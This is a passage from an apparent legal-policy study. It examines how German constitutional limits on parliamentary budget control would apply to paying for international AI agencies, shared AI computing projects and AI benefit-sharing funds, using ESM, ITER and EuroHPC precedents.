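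Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the budget and divides the expenses among the members, who must pay their shares. Under Article 18, each member has one vote, and budget questions need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. In practice, the Assembly adopts most budget decisions by consensus and rarely votes, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). If all 193 members voted, Germany and 64 others would have to vote against a budget to block it.

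The UN General Assembly sets the scale every three years, mainly by national income. The United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* lists the adjustments: reductions for heavy foreign debt and low income per head, a maximum share of 22%, and a minimum of 0.001%. The General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* puts Germany at 5.692% for 2025 to 2027, down from 6.111% in the previous three years, and China at 20.004%. The same resolution reaffirms that setting the scale is the Assembly's prerogative. Germany's percentage can therefore change without a German decision, and so can the budget it applies to.

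The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, according to the research institute IISD. Germany's share is about $196 million before adjustments.

Many proposals for an AI agency cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its budget must pass two bodies, each by two-thirds of those voting. The Board of Governors, which has 35 members and usually includes Germany, prepares the estimates. The General Conference of all members then approves them or sends them back with recommendations. If the whole Board votes, 12 governors can block a budget, so Germany would need only 11 allies there.

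The General Conference also sets the scale. The IAEA's *2025 年成员国经常预算会费分摊比额表* (2024), the Chinese text of its scale for 2025, derives each member's base rate from the UN scale and adjusts it for the two organisations' different memberships. The agency then charges 32 members more to cover what others do not pay for safeguards, the inspections that check whether states divert nuclear material. Germany's share should therefore be close to its UN share, and probably includes this surcharge. An AI agency with inspectors might well charge richer members extra for inspections in the same way.

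### How Germany budgets for dues

The federal budget lists membership dues as ordinary spending by the ministry responsible for the organization's field. The Foreign Office budgets for UN dues, the health ministry for WHO dues, and the research ministry for dues to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Each figure is only an estimate of what Germany will owe, and cutting it would not reduce the amount owed.

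The timing of the budgets weakens parliament's position further. The Bundestag normally adopts the federal budget in late November, and the UN usually adopts its own in late December. Member states then have 30 days to pay after receiving the bill. If the bill exceeds the estimate, the finance minister can approve the difference as unforeseen and unavoidable spending. Section 37 of the Federal Budget Code does not require a supplementary budget when the extra money meets a legal obligation. If an international body voted for an increase in December, Germany could therefore pay it in February without any vote in the Bundestag. From the second year, the higher amount would appear in the regular budget. This causes little trouble for ordinary dues, because they are small and change slowly.

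### The 2011 rules applied to dues

How the rules from the Greek and EFSF judgment apply to an AI agency's dues is a matter of inference.

The ban on blank authorisations would make it important for the treaty to define the agency's purpose precisely. If the treaty requires the agency to test AI models above a certain size and report the results, the Bundestag knows roughly what it is paying for. If it allows "all measures necessary for safe AI", the other members decide what the money is for. A vague purpose also makes the cost unpredictable, since a joint research programme can cost a hundred times as much as a scientific panel. WAICO's functions, as Magliveras lists them, include aligning technical standards, building capacity and encouraging an open-source ecosystem. A small office could do some of this work, but other parts could absorb almost any sum.

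The rule that compulsory dues would find hardest to meet is the one on burdens that parliament cannot foresee. The Bundestag can estimate next year's dues from this year's, but it cannot estimate the dues in ten years if a majority of members can set the budget freely. Under a UN-type treaty, the Bundestag has no further vote after the Act of Assent.

Dues are also a form of automatic liability, which the Court banned only where it is unconditional, unlimited and beyond parliament's influence. UN-style dues have no limit. The German delegate's vote gives the Bundestag some influence, though not much in an assembly of 193 members. Whether that influence is enough probably depends on the size of the dues, because in 2014 the Court required stronger parliamentary rights for larger liabilities.

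The rule against permanent liability for other states' free decisions fits dues less well, because Germany would take part in the agency's budget debate and receive its reports. Still, a member's share of the votes can be much smaller than its share of the dues. At the UN, the United States, China and Germany together pay almost 48% of the regular budget and have three of the 193 votes. A majority made up of members that pay little could approve a programme that costs them almost nothing.

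Dues of some tens of millions would be too small to trigger the remaining rules, on specific approval and continuing influence.

A lawyer attacking the treaty would do best to rely on the ESM ruling of 2012. The judges thought that treaty's ceiling probably held, but they still refused to let Germany ratify until the other members had confirmed it. An agency with an uncapped budget offers less certainty and, unlike the capped ESM, would probably need an exit clause. The lawyer could add that the open budget is a real risk because nobody knows what an AI agency will need in 2040, whereas a postal union's work is fairly predictable.

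The government would answer that Germany has paid IAEA dues since 1957 and UN dues since 1973 under treaties with the same features. The UN is an imperfect precedent because Article 24 of the Basic Law expressly allows Germany to join a system of collective security and to accept limits on its sovereignty there. The IAEA is a better precedent because it is a technical agency with inspectors. The government could also point out that majorities rarely use their power against the large payers. For example, the UN's 2026 budget abolished 2,900 posts, and many organisations freeze their dues for years.

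The defence has the better case if the agency is of ordinary size. The judges developed their rules for sums that could consume a federal budget, and it would be odd if those rules prevented Germany from paying for a few hundred inspectors. But the defence relies on the agency staying small, which a UN-type treaty does not guarantee.

### A budget that grows tenfold

Suppose a new AI agency has a yearly budget of $500 million and uses the UN scale. Ten years later, its members decide that it should run its own data centres for testing models. Two-thirds of them vote for a budget of $5 billion, but Germany votes against it.

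| Who belongs to the agency | Germany's dues at $500 million | Germany's dues at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All UN members | $28.5 million | $285 million |
| All except the United States | $36.5 million | $365 million |
| All except the United States and China | $49.1 million | $491 million |

The lower rows assume that the remaining members divide the departing members' shares in proportion to their own, so a large payer's departure raises everyone else's dues even if the budget stays the same. If the tenfold increase led both the United States and China to leave, Germany's bill would rise from $28.5 million to $491 million, about seventeen times the original amount.

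Even then the burden would be small. If a dollar is counted as a euro, $491 million is 0.14% of the 2019 federal budget. In 2022 the Court accepted a possible burden of at least €21 billion a year from the EU's joint debt. At Germany's UN share, the agency's budget would have to reach about $369 billion before Germany's dues matched that amount. A complaint from voters based only on the size of the dues would almost certainly fail.

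The Bundestag would nevertheless have lost control of a decision, because it would have approved one kind of agency and Germany would now have to pay for another, in an amount set by other governments. A parliamentary group could argue in a dispute between state organs that the Act of Assent never covered such a change. The best time to bring that case would be before ratification, while the Court can still make German membership conditional on a better treaty. Once Germany has joined, a ruling against the dues would put Germany in breach of the treaty.

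### Ceilings, consent and withdrawal

Three kinds of clause could restore the Bundestag's power to decide. The table applies each to the same vote, assuming all UN members belong to the agency.

| Clause | What Germany owes after the vote | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The budget may not exceed $600 million unless every member ratifies an amendment | At most $34.2 million a year | Money for new tasks until the last member ratifies |
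| An increase of more than 10% over the level a member last approved binds only members that agree | $31.3 million a year until Germany agrees | Certainty about its income when it grows |
| A member may leave with one year's notice | $285 million for the notice year, then nothing | Germany's dues, and perhaps its cooperation |

A ceiling meets the German rules most directly, because the Bundestag would know the maximum when it approved the treaty. It should apply to each member's payment as well as to the total budget, since Germany's dues could otherwise still rise when another member leaves. Curl suggests linking dues to what members gain, for instance to the number of their researchers at a joint project. He would also cap dues in some cases, to keep members from manipulating the numbers.

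If the ceiling is set in fixed amounts, inflation will reduce what the agency can buy over time. UN Tourism, whose members froze their dues in nominal terms, reports that it lost 8% of its purchasing power in each two-year budget. At that rate, $500 million in ten years would buy about what $330 million buys today. Drafters can avoid this by linking the ceiling to inflation. A ceiling still leaves the agency fairly independent in its daily work, since no single government can cut an approved budget below it.

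A treaty could set the consent threshold for any large increase at unanimity, which would give Germany a veto. But every other state whose AI industry the agency inspects would also have one, and the United States or China could use it to deny the agency the money it needs to inspect their companies properly. Weighting votes by dues would not solve this, because Germany could block a decision alone only if it required more than 94.3% of the votes, and that threshold would also give the United States, China and Japan a veto.

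Letting willing members pay for the increase would be less damaging. The agency would keep its compulsory core, as Curl wants, and only its growth would depend on governments' goodwill. The clause should measure the 10% against the last level that the national parliament approved. If it measured each increase against the previous year, the budget could grow by 10% annually and reach 2.6 times its original size in ten years without a new vote in the Bundestag.

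A right to withdraw gives parliament the least control, but it does not affect the agency unless a member uses it. WAICO's treaty allows withdrawal after at least one year's notice, and members that leave still owe their unpaid dues. The IAEA's members can also leave, but must pay for the year in which they do so. For Germany, such a clause would limit the damage from the vote to raise dues tenfold to roughly one year's dues. It does not satisfy the rule that the Bundestag must consent *before* an unforeseeable burden arises, though a court might accept it for $285 million. The government, not the Bundestag, gives notice under a treaty, so the Act of Assent would also have to oblige the government to withdraw if the dues passed a certain amount without parliament's approval.

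The threat of withdrawal can also weaken an agency's independence. An agency could probably cope with losing the 5.7% of its dues that Germany pays. But if the United States threatens to withdraw its 22%, the staff have a strong reason to avoid offending it, and Curl's objection to voluntary funding applies again. An inflation-linked ceiling on dues, with voluntary payments above it, therefore seems the best bargain for both sides. The Bundestag would know the maximum it could owe, and the agency would have a core income that no government could lawfully reduce on its own.

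### Losing the vote for late payment

A UN member faces no formal penalty for unpaid dues until its arrears equal its dues for the previous two full years, when it loses its vote in the General Assembly under Article 19 of the Charter. The Assembly may still let it vote if circumstances beyond its control prevented it from paying. The IAEA's statute has a similar two-year rule. In the ESM, by contrast, a member that misses a single payment immediately loses all its votes.

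At its current rate, Germany could owe the UN almost $400 million before losing its vote. Late payment is common. According to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* (2026), only 55 members paid their 2026 dues in full within the 30-day period, and 143 had done so by 1 October. Turkmenportal's *The UN is facing a liquidity crisis due to delayed contributions* (2026) put the American debt to the regular budget at about $2.2 billion in early February, including the current year's dues of roughly $760 million. Without those dues, the debt was slightly below two years' worth, so by this estimate the United States could have kept its vote.

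This leniency matters for the German rules. Germany protects its veto in the ESM by paying on time, but losing one vote matters much less in an assembly where the other members can outvote it anyway. The Bundestag could withhold a disputed increase for a year or more while it negotiates. Germany would still be breaching the treaty, and if many members did the same, the agency would soon run out of cash, as the UN nearly has.

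An AI agency could penalize late payment much more severely than the UN does. Curl suggests that it might suspend a debtor's access to model evaluations, computing power or emergency assistance. These penalties would help the agency collect its dues, but they would also make it harder for a parliament to refuse an increase it had never approved. If German regulators relied on the agency's tests to decide which AI systems were safe to use, the Bundestag would be very unlikely to risk losing those tests over $285 million.

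Curl also wants some flexibility for members in difficulty, and cites CERN, which temporarily suspended Greece's fees during the debt crisis so that the country could keep its own research institutes open. A similar clause could cover budget disputes. A member that contests an increase would pay its previous dues and keep its vote and access until its parliament decided.

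## Shared computing projects and their cost overruns

Governments that have paid for part of a shared data centre are under pressure to pay for the rest, because a half-finished one is of little use. An agency that runs short of money, by contrast, can postpone a report or hire fewer inspectors. The cost of a data centre may also rise steeply after governments have committed to the project. Whether the Bundestag could control such a rise depends mainly on the project's legal form and on how its founding text divides the costs.

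### A laboratory, a joint undertaking or a company

Some proposals call for a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that governments would found by treaty. Curl would give researchers outside industry enough computing power for cutting-edge work, without trying to match the largest companies. The Allen Institute for AI does such work with about $30 million of computing a year.

At CERN each member has one vote, however much it pays. Under the CERN convention, members contribute according to national income, and the council adopts the contribution scale and the budget by two-thirds majorities. The convention sets no maximum sum for any member. The council may limit spending on a programme for an initial period, and it can then raise that limit only if no participating member objects. Such a limit would meet most of the German concerns, but the council does not have to set one.

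The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, follows a different model. An EU regulation created it, so Germany joined without an Act of Assent. Its statutes, adopted in 2021, protect members from unexpected bills. The undertaking may not commit more money than its members have provided or promised, so if funds run out, the project has to shrink. Its governing board adopts an annual budget and must adapt it to the EU's contribution. Members are liable for the undertaking's debts only up to the contributions they have made. A member that defaults loses its vote until it pays, but the others need not cover the missing money, whereas in the ESM they might have to.

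A jointly guaranteed computing company would resemble the EFSF. It would borrow to build data centres and repay the loans by selling computing time, and its member states would pay only if it defaulted. In 2010 the European Commission considered a loan for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, but rejected it because the project had no income from which to repay. A computing company would have income from customers, but its chips would lose value quickly. If it defaulted for lack of customers, its member states would have to pay when its equipment was worth little.

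### The AI gigafactories

Europe's largest current shared computing scheme uses the EuroHPC model. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows the EuroHPC undertaking to support "AI gigafactories", data centres big enough to train and run very large AI models. The EU may pay up to 17% of the investment in a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must contribute at least as much. A consortium, usually led by industry, covers the remaining investment and all the running costs.

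Suppose the infrastructure costs €4 billion. The EU could pay up to €680 million and the states might pay the same, which leaves €2.64 billion to the consortium. If the price rises to €5 billion, the regulation does not oblige the EU to pay more, because 17% is a maximum. The consortium would have to cover the extra billion unless public bodies decide to help.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) opened the competition for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Public bodies will buy computing time in advance, making them an "anchor customer" in the words of EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026) lists Germany among the 18 participating states and gives the maximum EU payments.

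| Type of project | Number | EU money per project, first phase | EU money per project, second phase | EU maximum for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (lot 1) | Up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Larger (lot 2) | Up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

With matching national money, the total comes to €10 billion. If Germany alone matched the EU's maximum for one larger gigafactory, it would owe €1 billion over both phases. Much of the money is still uncertain. The EU's part of the first phase is €1 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), the news site TNW's report on the launch, put the committed money at about the same amount. Most of the rest is supposed to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

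In October the European Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reports that five firms, including Nokia and Telia, joined forces in November for a Nordic-Baltic bid. By then the undertaking had given bidders for the smaller projects until 4 February 2027 because member states needed time to complete their budgetary procedures and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

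The regulation had asked for the states' commitments before the competition opened. In its answers to bidders' questions, EuroHPC JU treats that early commitment as essentially a statement of support for a gigafactory on the state's territory. The delay is awkward for companies that want to order chips, but from a parliament's point of view the order is right, because national budget authorities decide before anyone owes money.

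A consortium could still go bankrupt halfway through. Governments would then lose computing time they had counted on, and they would certainly face requests for a rescue. But they could refuse, and more easily than ITER's members could.

### What happened at ITER

The EU's nuclear community, Euratom, signed the ITER agreement in 2006 with China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. The agreement runs for an initial 35 years. The European Commission's *ITER status and possible way forward* (2010) cites a 2001 estimate that construction would cost €5.9 billion in 2008 prices. Europe took on five elevenths of this, or €2.7 billion, and each of the others took on one eleventh. France pays a fifth of the European share.

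| Date of figure | Cost to Europe | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | €2.7 billion | Construction |
| 2010 | €7.2 billion | Construction up to 2020, plus Europe's own ITER agency |
| 2017 | €10.3 billion, on top of earlier spending | Construction and running costs from 2021 to 2035 |
| 2025 | €25.8 billion | Europe's whole contribution |

These figures use different price levels and cover different things, so it would be wrong to say that the cost rose almost tenfold, but the increase is still very large. The 2017 figure comes from Research Professional News (2017), and the latest comes from the EU's auditors, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power*. The auditors' estimate had risen by €4.2 billion, which made them doubt whether the EU could finance its commitments. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the latest rise to defective components, inflation and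 supply-chain problems.

The members had mostly promised components rather than money, and each had to deliver its components whatever they finally cost. If, for example, Europe promised magnets that the agreement valued at €100 million and they ended up costing €250 million, Europe would pay the full €250 million but get credit for only €100 million. Europe and Japan would not pay towards each other's overruns. The European Commission admitted that, as a result, nobody would ever know the final cost of the whole machine.

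This arrangement gives every member a reason to control its own costs and protects each from the others' mistakes, but it doesn't limit what a member may have to spend. Europe was especially exposed because it had the largest share and had to provide, early on, the buildings that the other members were waiting for.

By spring 2010 Euratom was about €1.4 billion short for ITER in 2012 and 2013 alone. Besides a loan, the European Commission considered taking money from other EU programmes, asking member states for extra contributions, and raising the ceiling of the EU budget. It advised against large cuts elsewhere. None of the options involved delivering fewer components. On 12 July the EU governments approved the higher cost without debate, according to Agence Europe's *EU seeks agreement on funding of ITER* (2010). Physics Today's *EU transfers research funds to bail out ITER* (2010) reported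 that part of the money would come from the EU's central research fund after all.

The governments also capped Europe's construction spending at €6.6 billion up to 2020. But a member's self-imposed cap limits only what it plans to spend. Europe still owed its partners the components, and when the period ended, the EU approved another €5.61 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Research Professional News' *Council approves €5.61 billion for 2021-27*.

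National parliaments had very little say. Euratom was the party to the agreement, and the money came mainly from the EU budget, so the Bundestag could try to influence the German minister in Brussels but could not refuse a German payment. Europe had some leverage because the members had to agree on a new plan for the project's scope, schedule and cost. The Commission withheld its agreement to the proposed schedule while demanding better management and cost control. Such pressure is useful, though delaying this kind of project tends to raise its cost.

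A computing project would probably run over budget for different reasons than ITER, which needs parts that nobody has built before. A data centre can buy chips that are already on sale, so the risk lies more in how much computing power the project commits to. To qualify as a gigafactory, a site needs three to four times as many of the most advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factories have now, and a treaty that promised to keep up with the leading companies would have a target that moves every year. Members could then face a much larger bill even if every purchase came in on budget.

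### One overrun under three clauses

No German court has ruled on a shared computing project, so what follows is an inference from the rescue-fund cases. Suppose a treaty laboratory expects to spend €10 billion on data centres, and Germany's share is 15%. The cost then rises to €25 billion, a slightly smaller proportional increase than in Europe's ITER cost estimate between 2001 and 2010. If the laboratory has callable capital, its members subscribe €15 billion, with €10 billion paid in and the rest callable.

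| Clause in the treaty | Germany owes at €10 billion | Germany owes at €25 billion | Money the project still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed contribution | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | €15 billion |
| 15% of whatever the project costs | €1.5 billion | €3.75 billion | None |
| Callable capital | €1.5 billion | €2.25 billion | €10 billion |

The fixed contribution should pass without difficulty, because the Bundestag knows the sum when it adopts the Act of Assent and nobody can demand more without a new agreement. The Bundestag could legally refuse extra money later, but it would be under some pressure to approve it, because a refusal might waste the first €1.5 billion. Gauweiler made a similar complaint about the votes on Greece and Cyprus, and the judges did not treat that sort of pressure as a violation.

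A clause that commits Germany to a share of the actual cost is the most likely to fail, because the Bundestag cannot foresee the burden and has no second vote before it arises. The government could argue that an extra €2.25 billion is only 0.6% of the 2019 federal budget, far too little to threaten parliament's control of it. That might persuade the Court in this example. However, the clause would be the same if the project cost €250 billion, and the judges would have to assess the treaty before anyone knew the final figure. A consent clause like the one for an agency's dues would fix the problem.

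Callable capital falls between the two. Under the ESM rulings, Germany can accept capital calls that the Bundestag does not vote on, provided the total is certain. But the Court relied partly on the fact that calls on the ESM would mostly result from loans the Bundestag had approved one by one, whereas calls for a data centre would result from construction bills and chip prices. Protection of the budget would therefore depend almost entirely on the ceiling, and the treaty should state clearly that the ceiling holds even if other members fail to pay.

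### Why 15 percent is not enough

How firm the ceiling is depends on the procedure for raising it. In the example, the laboratory has called all its capital and still lacks €10 billion. Its board proposes a capital increase to raise that sum. Votes are proportional to capital, and the increase needs 80% of them. Germany votes no, but the increase passes because the other members hold 85%.

If the treaty obliges every member to take part, Germany owes 15% of the new capital, or €1.5 billion. Added to the earlier €2.25 billion, this brings its total to €3.75 billion, the same as under the open-ended clause. A ceiling therefore gives the Bundestag no lasting protection if other members can raise it against Germany's vote.

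To block the increase, Germany would have to find partners with more than 5% of the votes. A threshold above 85% would let Germany block it alone, but would give the same power to any other member with at least as large a share. The judges insisted on a German veto for the ESM but might not here, because a payment of €1.5 billion would hardly affect overall budgetary responsibility. They would still have to explain how parliament could foresee a burden that other governments can increase.

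As with an agency's dues, a better solution for most projects is to bind only the members that agree to the increase. If the others put up the whole €10 billion, Germany's contribution stays at €2.25 billion, and its share of the project's capital, now €25 billion, falls from 15% to 9%. The gigafactory rules give public funders computing time in proportion to what they paid. Under a similar rule, German researchers would get a smaller share of the enlarged machine's computing time, a real disadvantage that the Bundestag would have chosen to accept.

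### Fitting a ten-year project into yearly budgets

Even when a treaty satisfies all the rules on international commitments, Germany has to fund it through its own budget, and the Court has been much stricter about domestic budgeting. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) concerned €60 billion in borrowing that the Bundestag had authorised during the pandemic but the government had not needed. In January 2022 the Bundestag passed a statute that moved the authorisation to a climate fund for use in later years and backdated the change to the 2021 budget. After 197 members of the Bundestag challenged the statute, the Court declared it void.

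The debt brake allows extra borrowing in an emergency, but the legislature must show how the borrowing helps to overcome that emergency, and the Court found that it had not done so convincingly. The Court also objected that the Bundestag had passed the supplementary budget after the year it covered had ended. Most important for long projects, the Court held that borrowing limits apply separately to each year. An authorisation to borrow normally lapses at the end of its year, and the legislature may not get around this by moving it into a special fund.

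The Federal Constitutional Court quoted its own rescue-fund judgments in defence of such limits. It accepted €190 billion for the ESM but struck down €60 billion of domestic borrowing because the debt brake contains precise rules that the judges could apply strictly, while the Basic Law has none for the size of a guarantee.

For a computing project, this means that Germany cannot use an emergency in one year to borrow its whole contribution and then spend it over ten. It could budget a fixed contribution of €1.5 billion as €150 million a year. An overrun is harder to fit into the budget, because the extra money falls due in particular years and has to come from taxes, cuts elsewhere or borrowing within each year's limit. The emergency exception would not cover a rise in chip prices, because it applies only to natural disasters and unusual emergencies beyond the state's control that seriously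 harm its finances.

The constitutional amendment of March 2025 allows more borrowing, but only for certain purposes. If spending on defence and some other security tasks, including the protection of information technology, exceeds 1% of GDP, the excess is exempt from the borrowing limit. The amendment also permits a special fund of up to €500 billion for additional investment in infrastructure and climate neutrality, with its own power to borrow outside the debt brake. A data centre in Germany might well count as infrastructure, but German payments towards the electricity bill of a laboratory abroad would be harder to justify. A civilian research project would not count as a security task just because it concerns AI.

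These constraints could push a government towards the jointly guaranteed company. A guarantee needs no cash at the start, and the debt brake may not restrict it, so the finance ministry could support a large project without cutting anything in this year's budget. If the company later failed, the government could have to pay everything it had guaranteed in a single year.

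## Funds that share the benefits of AI between countries

A benefit-sharing fund would pass part of the gains from AI, or access to AI, to countries that lack it. Its contributors would get no return as direct as the computing time a country can expect for helping to pay for a shared data centre. No German court has ruled on such a fund, so everything below about how the Basic Law would apply to one is inference.

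### What the money would buy

The most detailed plan comes from the UN. In September 2024, one of its advisory bodies recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Member states then asked Secretary-General António Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to *Objective 5.9*, a UN page that tracks the request. He responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*.

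Guterres sorted countries into five tiers. Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and internet, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. The fund would help them reach the next tier, where a country has some computing power, usable data, trained people and the ability to adapt existing AI models. He put the initial need at $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to move a group of countries up within two to four years. The money would mostly have to be grants, because private investors expect too little return in these countries.

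Others want something more permanent. The Third World Network quotes two civil-society coalitions that call for "a global facility for public compute", a network of research centres that scientists everywhere could use. The South Centre (2026) wants the fund to help finance AI infrastructure in developing countries. The difference matters to a parliament estimating the cost, because a fund meant to keep poorer countries close to the leading ones would need more money whenever the leaders spent more. A fund that brings countries up to a fixed minimum can close once it has done so, and Guterres suggested a time limit and an exit strategy.

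### The voluntary options and what followed

Under the United Nations plan, gifts from governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Large technology platforms could contribute between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, transactions worth $1 trillion would yield $500 million. Guterres described this contribution as "donation-based rather than taxation-based". Creditor countries could also cancel debts if the debtor spent an equivalent sum on AI. The fund could also receive the proceeds of bonds that donors repay over many years.

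States have shown more interest in cooperating than in paying. At the UN's review of digital policy in December 2025, developing countries asked for new financial mechanisms, the United States opposed them, and the EU preferred to coordinate existing ones better, according to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025). States agreed on a task force that must work within existing resources and report in 2027, according to the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*.

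In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) quotes him as calling "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in July he promised recommendations for the fund "soon". The fund was still a proposal at a summit in Barbados in late November, a month before he was due to leave office, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Participants there also proposed regional pools of AI chips that governments, businesses and philanthropies would pay for jointly, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

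His other suggestion, a network of training and research centres, did launch in July 2026, with members from more than 20 countries. The German Foreign Office nominated HIIG, a Berlin institute, as the first German member (HIIG, 2026). Joining a network costs a government very little. Some money is also moving outside the UN plan. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a separate initiative by the African Development Bank and the UN's development agency, starting in five countries.

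The UN's existing Digital Cooperation Fund gives some idea of how much purely voluntary contributions can raise. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports total commitments of $8.6 million since 2023, with Germany among the donors. That is about 0.3% of Guterres's target, though the comparison is a little unfair because this fund mainly supports policy work and was never meant to buy computers. Still, people who want a large AI fund have reason to look for money that governments cannot withhold.

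### Pledges that bind

A gift that the Bundestag approves in the yearly budget raises no constitutional problem, since a later Bundestag can stop giving. Some of the UN's voluntary options would bind donors for much longer. Guterres took the bond idea from the vaccine alliance Gavi. Gavi's donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank helps turn the pledges into bonds, and Gavi can spend the proceeds at once. The donors' later payments repay the bondholders.

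Suppose Germany pledged €20 million a year for 15 years to an AI fund on this model. The fund could spend most of the €300 million in its first few years. A Bundestag elected near the end of the period would then be paying for computers no longer in use, and it could not cancel the pledge. This should still be lawful, because parliament would know the total before the government signed. The pledge would need a commitment appropriation or a treaty with an Act of Assent, and it should exclude any duty to cover other donors' defaults, which would make the total uncertain.

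Debt relief is easier to overlook because Germany pays nothing out. If it cancels a €100 million loan in return for AI spending by the debtor, the federal budget loses the repayments. The 2011 rule on unforeseeable burdens also covers lost revenue. A single cancellation for a known sum poses no problem if parliament has authorised it, but a treaty that let an international committee decide which debts Germany must forgive would pose one.

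Members could instead pay assessed contributions, which would raise the same questions as an agency's dues. At its current UN share of 5.692%, Germany would owe about $171 million toward a $3 billion fund.

### A share of AI profits

A fund could also receive a fixed percentage of AI profits, so nobody would have to predict how profitable AI will become. The fund would grow with profits, and poorer countries would share in them even if they became enormous. The idea is difficult for the Bundestag because it would have to approve a percentage without knowing the sum.

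How difficult depends on whose profits the formula uses. The figures below are invented, apart from Germany's UN share.

| Clause in the treaty | Germany's payment if AI earns little | Germany's payment if AI earns a lot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the tax that the German federal budget collects on AI profits | Tax of €1 billion: €50 million | Tax of €20 billion: €1 billion |
| Germany's UN share of 1% of worldwide AI profits | Profits of €100 billion: €57 million | Profits of €5 trillion: €2.85 billion |
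| The same, with a cap of €200 million a year | €57 million | €200 million |

Under the first clause, Germany can never owe more than a twentieth of the revenue it has just collected. The Bundestag cannot calculate the payment in euros ten years ahead, but it knows that each extra euro owed requires at least twenty euros of extra revenue. A court could reasonably accept that. The second clause does not tie the payment to German revenue, so if most of the profits arise in California or Shenzhen, Germany will owe more even though other governments collect the tax.

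Even €2.85 billion is only 0.8% of the 2019 federal budget, far below the ultimate limit. The objection would rest on the German Federal Constitutional Court's ban on "incalculable burdens" that parliament has not approved. A formula with no maximum and no second vote fits that description quite well, although its defenders could say that a known percentage makes the burden calculable in a sense.

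A second uncertainty is what counts as "AI profits". A company that sells access to a model clearly earns them, but a carmaker whose factory runs on AI may or may not. If the fund's board could decide the definition, other governments could increase Germany's payment without changing the percentage. The treaty should therefore define the term, so that the Bundestag can read the definition before it votes.

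Supporters of such funds may dislike a cap, since the funds would matter most if profits became extraordinarily large. They could express the cap as a share of national income, as the EU does for its own budget. With a German national income of €4 trillion, a cap of 0.01% would allow payments of up to €400 million. If AI doubled that income, the cap would double too. The Bundestag would still not know the exact sum in advance, but the maximum payment would grow only as fast as the German economy.

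### Levies on companies

Raising money directly from companies seems to avoid drawing on the budget. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Such a promise binds the company and does not affect the Bundestag's powers. The platform donations in the UN plan work the same way.

Germany could also adopt a levy itself and send the proceeds abroad. Guterres points to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health organisation Unitaid since 2006. France and other participating countries introduced the charge in their own law. If the Bundestag did the same for AI services, it would keep nearly full control, because it would set the rate and a later majority could lower or abolish the levy.

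A constitutional problem arises when an international body sets the levy. The 2011 judgment, following the Lisbon judgment of 2009, holds that democracy is violated if decisions on the type and amount of levies citizens must pay move "to a considerable extent" to the supranational level. Parliament would then lose part of its power over revenue, even if it still decided on all spending.

The EU already sets customs duties, so the Court evidently doesn't reserve every levy to the Bundestag. A charge of 0.05% on one kind of digital transaction would be a tiny part of German public revenue, so it probably wouldn't count as considerable. One could also argue that a levy on companies is not a levy on citizens, but this defence is weak because companies pass costs on to customers and the Court is concerned with who decides on public burdens. The stronger defence is to fix the rate and the taxable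 services in the treaty. If a majority of members could later raise the rate to 5% and extend it to every business that uses AI, the levy might become considerable after the Bundestag had given up its vote.

The levy would also affect the German budget indirectly. Suppose an international levy takes €500 million from companies in Germany. If the companies may deduct it from taxable profits and the tax rate is 30%, German governments at all levels lose €150 million. If the treaty lets companies subtract the levy from the tax they owe, the loss is the full €500 million. No budget line would show this as a payment to the fund, so members of parliament could easily miss it. Under the rule on lost revenue, a court should review the second arrangement much as it would a German contribution of €500 million.

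### When recipients decide on the spending

In a benefit-sharing fund, other states would decide how to use German money, possibly for decades. Opponents of the euro rescue would see this as the transfer union they had warned about, and they could invoke the Constitutional Court's ban on making Germany permanently liable for decisions that other states make freely.

That objection works only if the recipients' decisions can change what Germany owes. Suppose Germany pays €100 million a year into a fund, and a recipient spends its grant on computers that nobody uses. The grant is wasted, but Germany still owes €100 million a year. German voters may resent the waste, but it is hard to call it liability. Ordinary development aid carries the same risk of waste.

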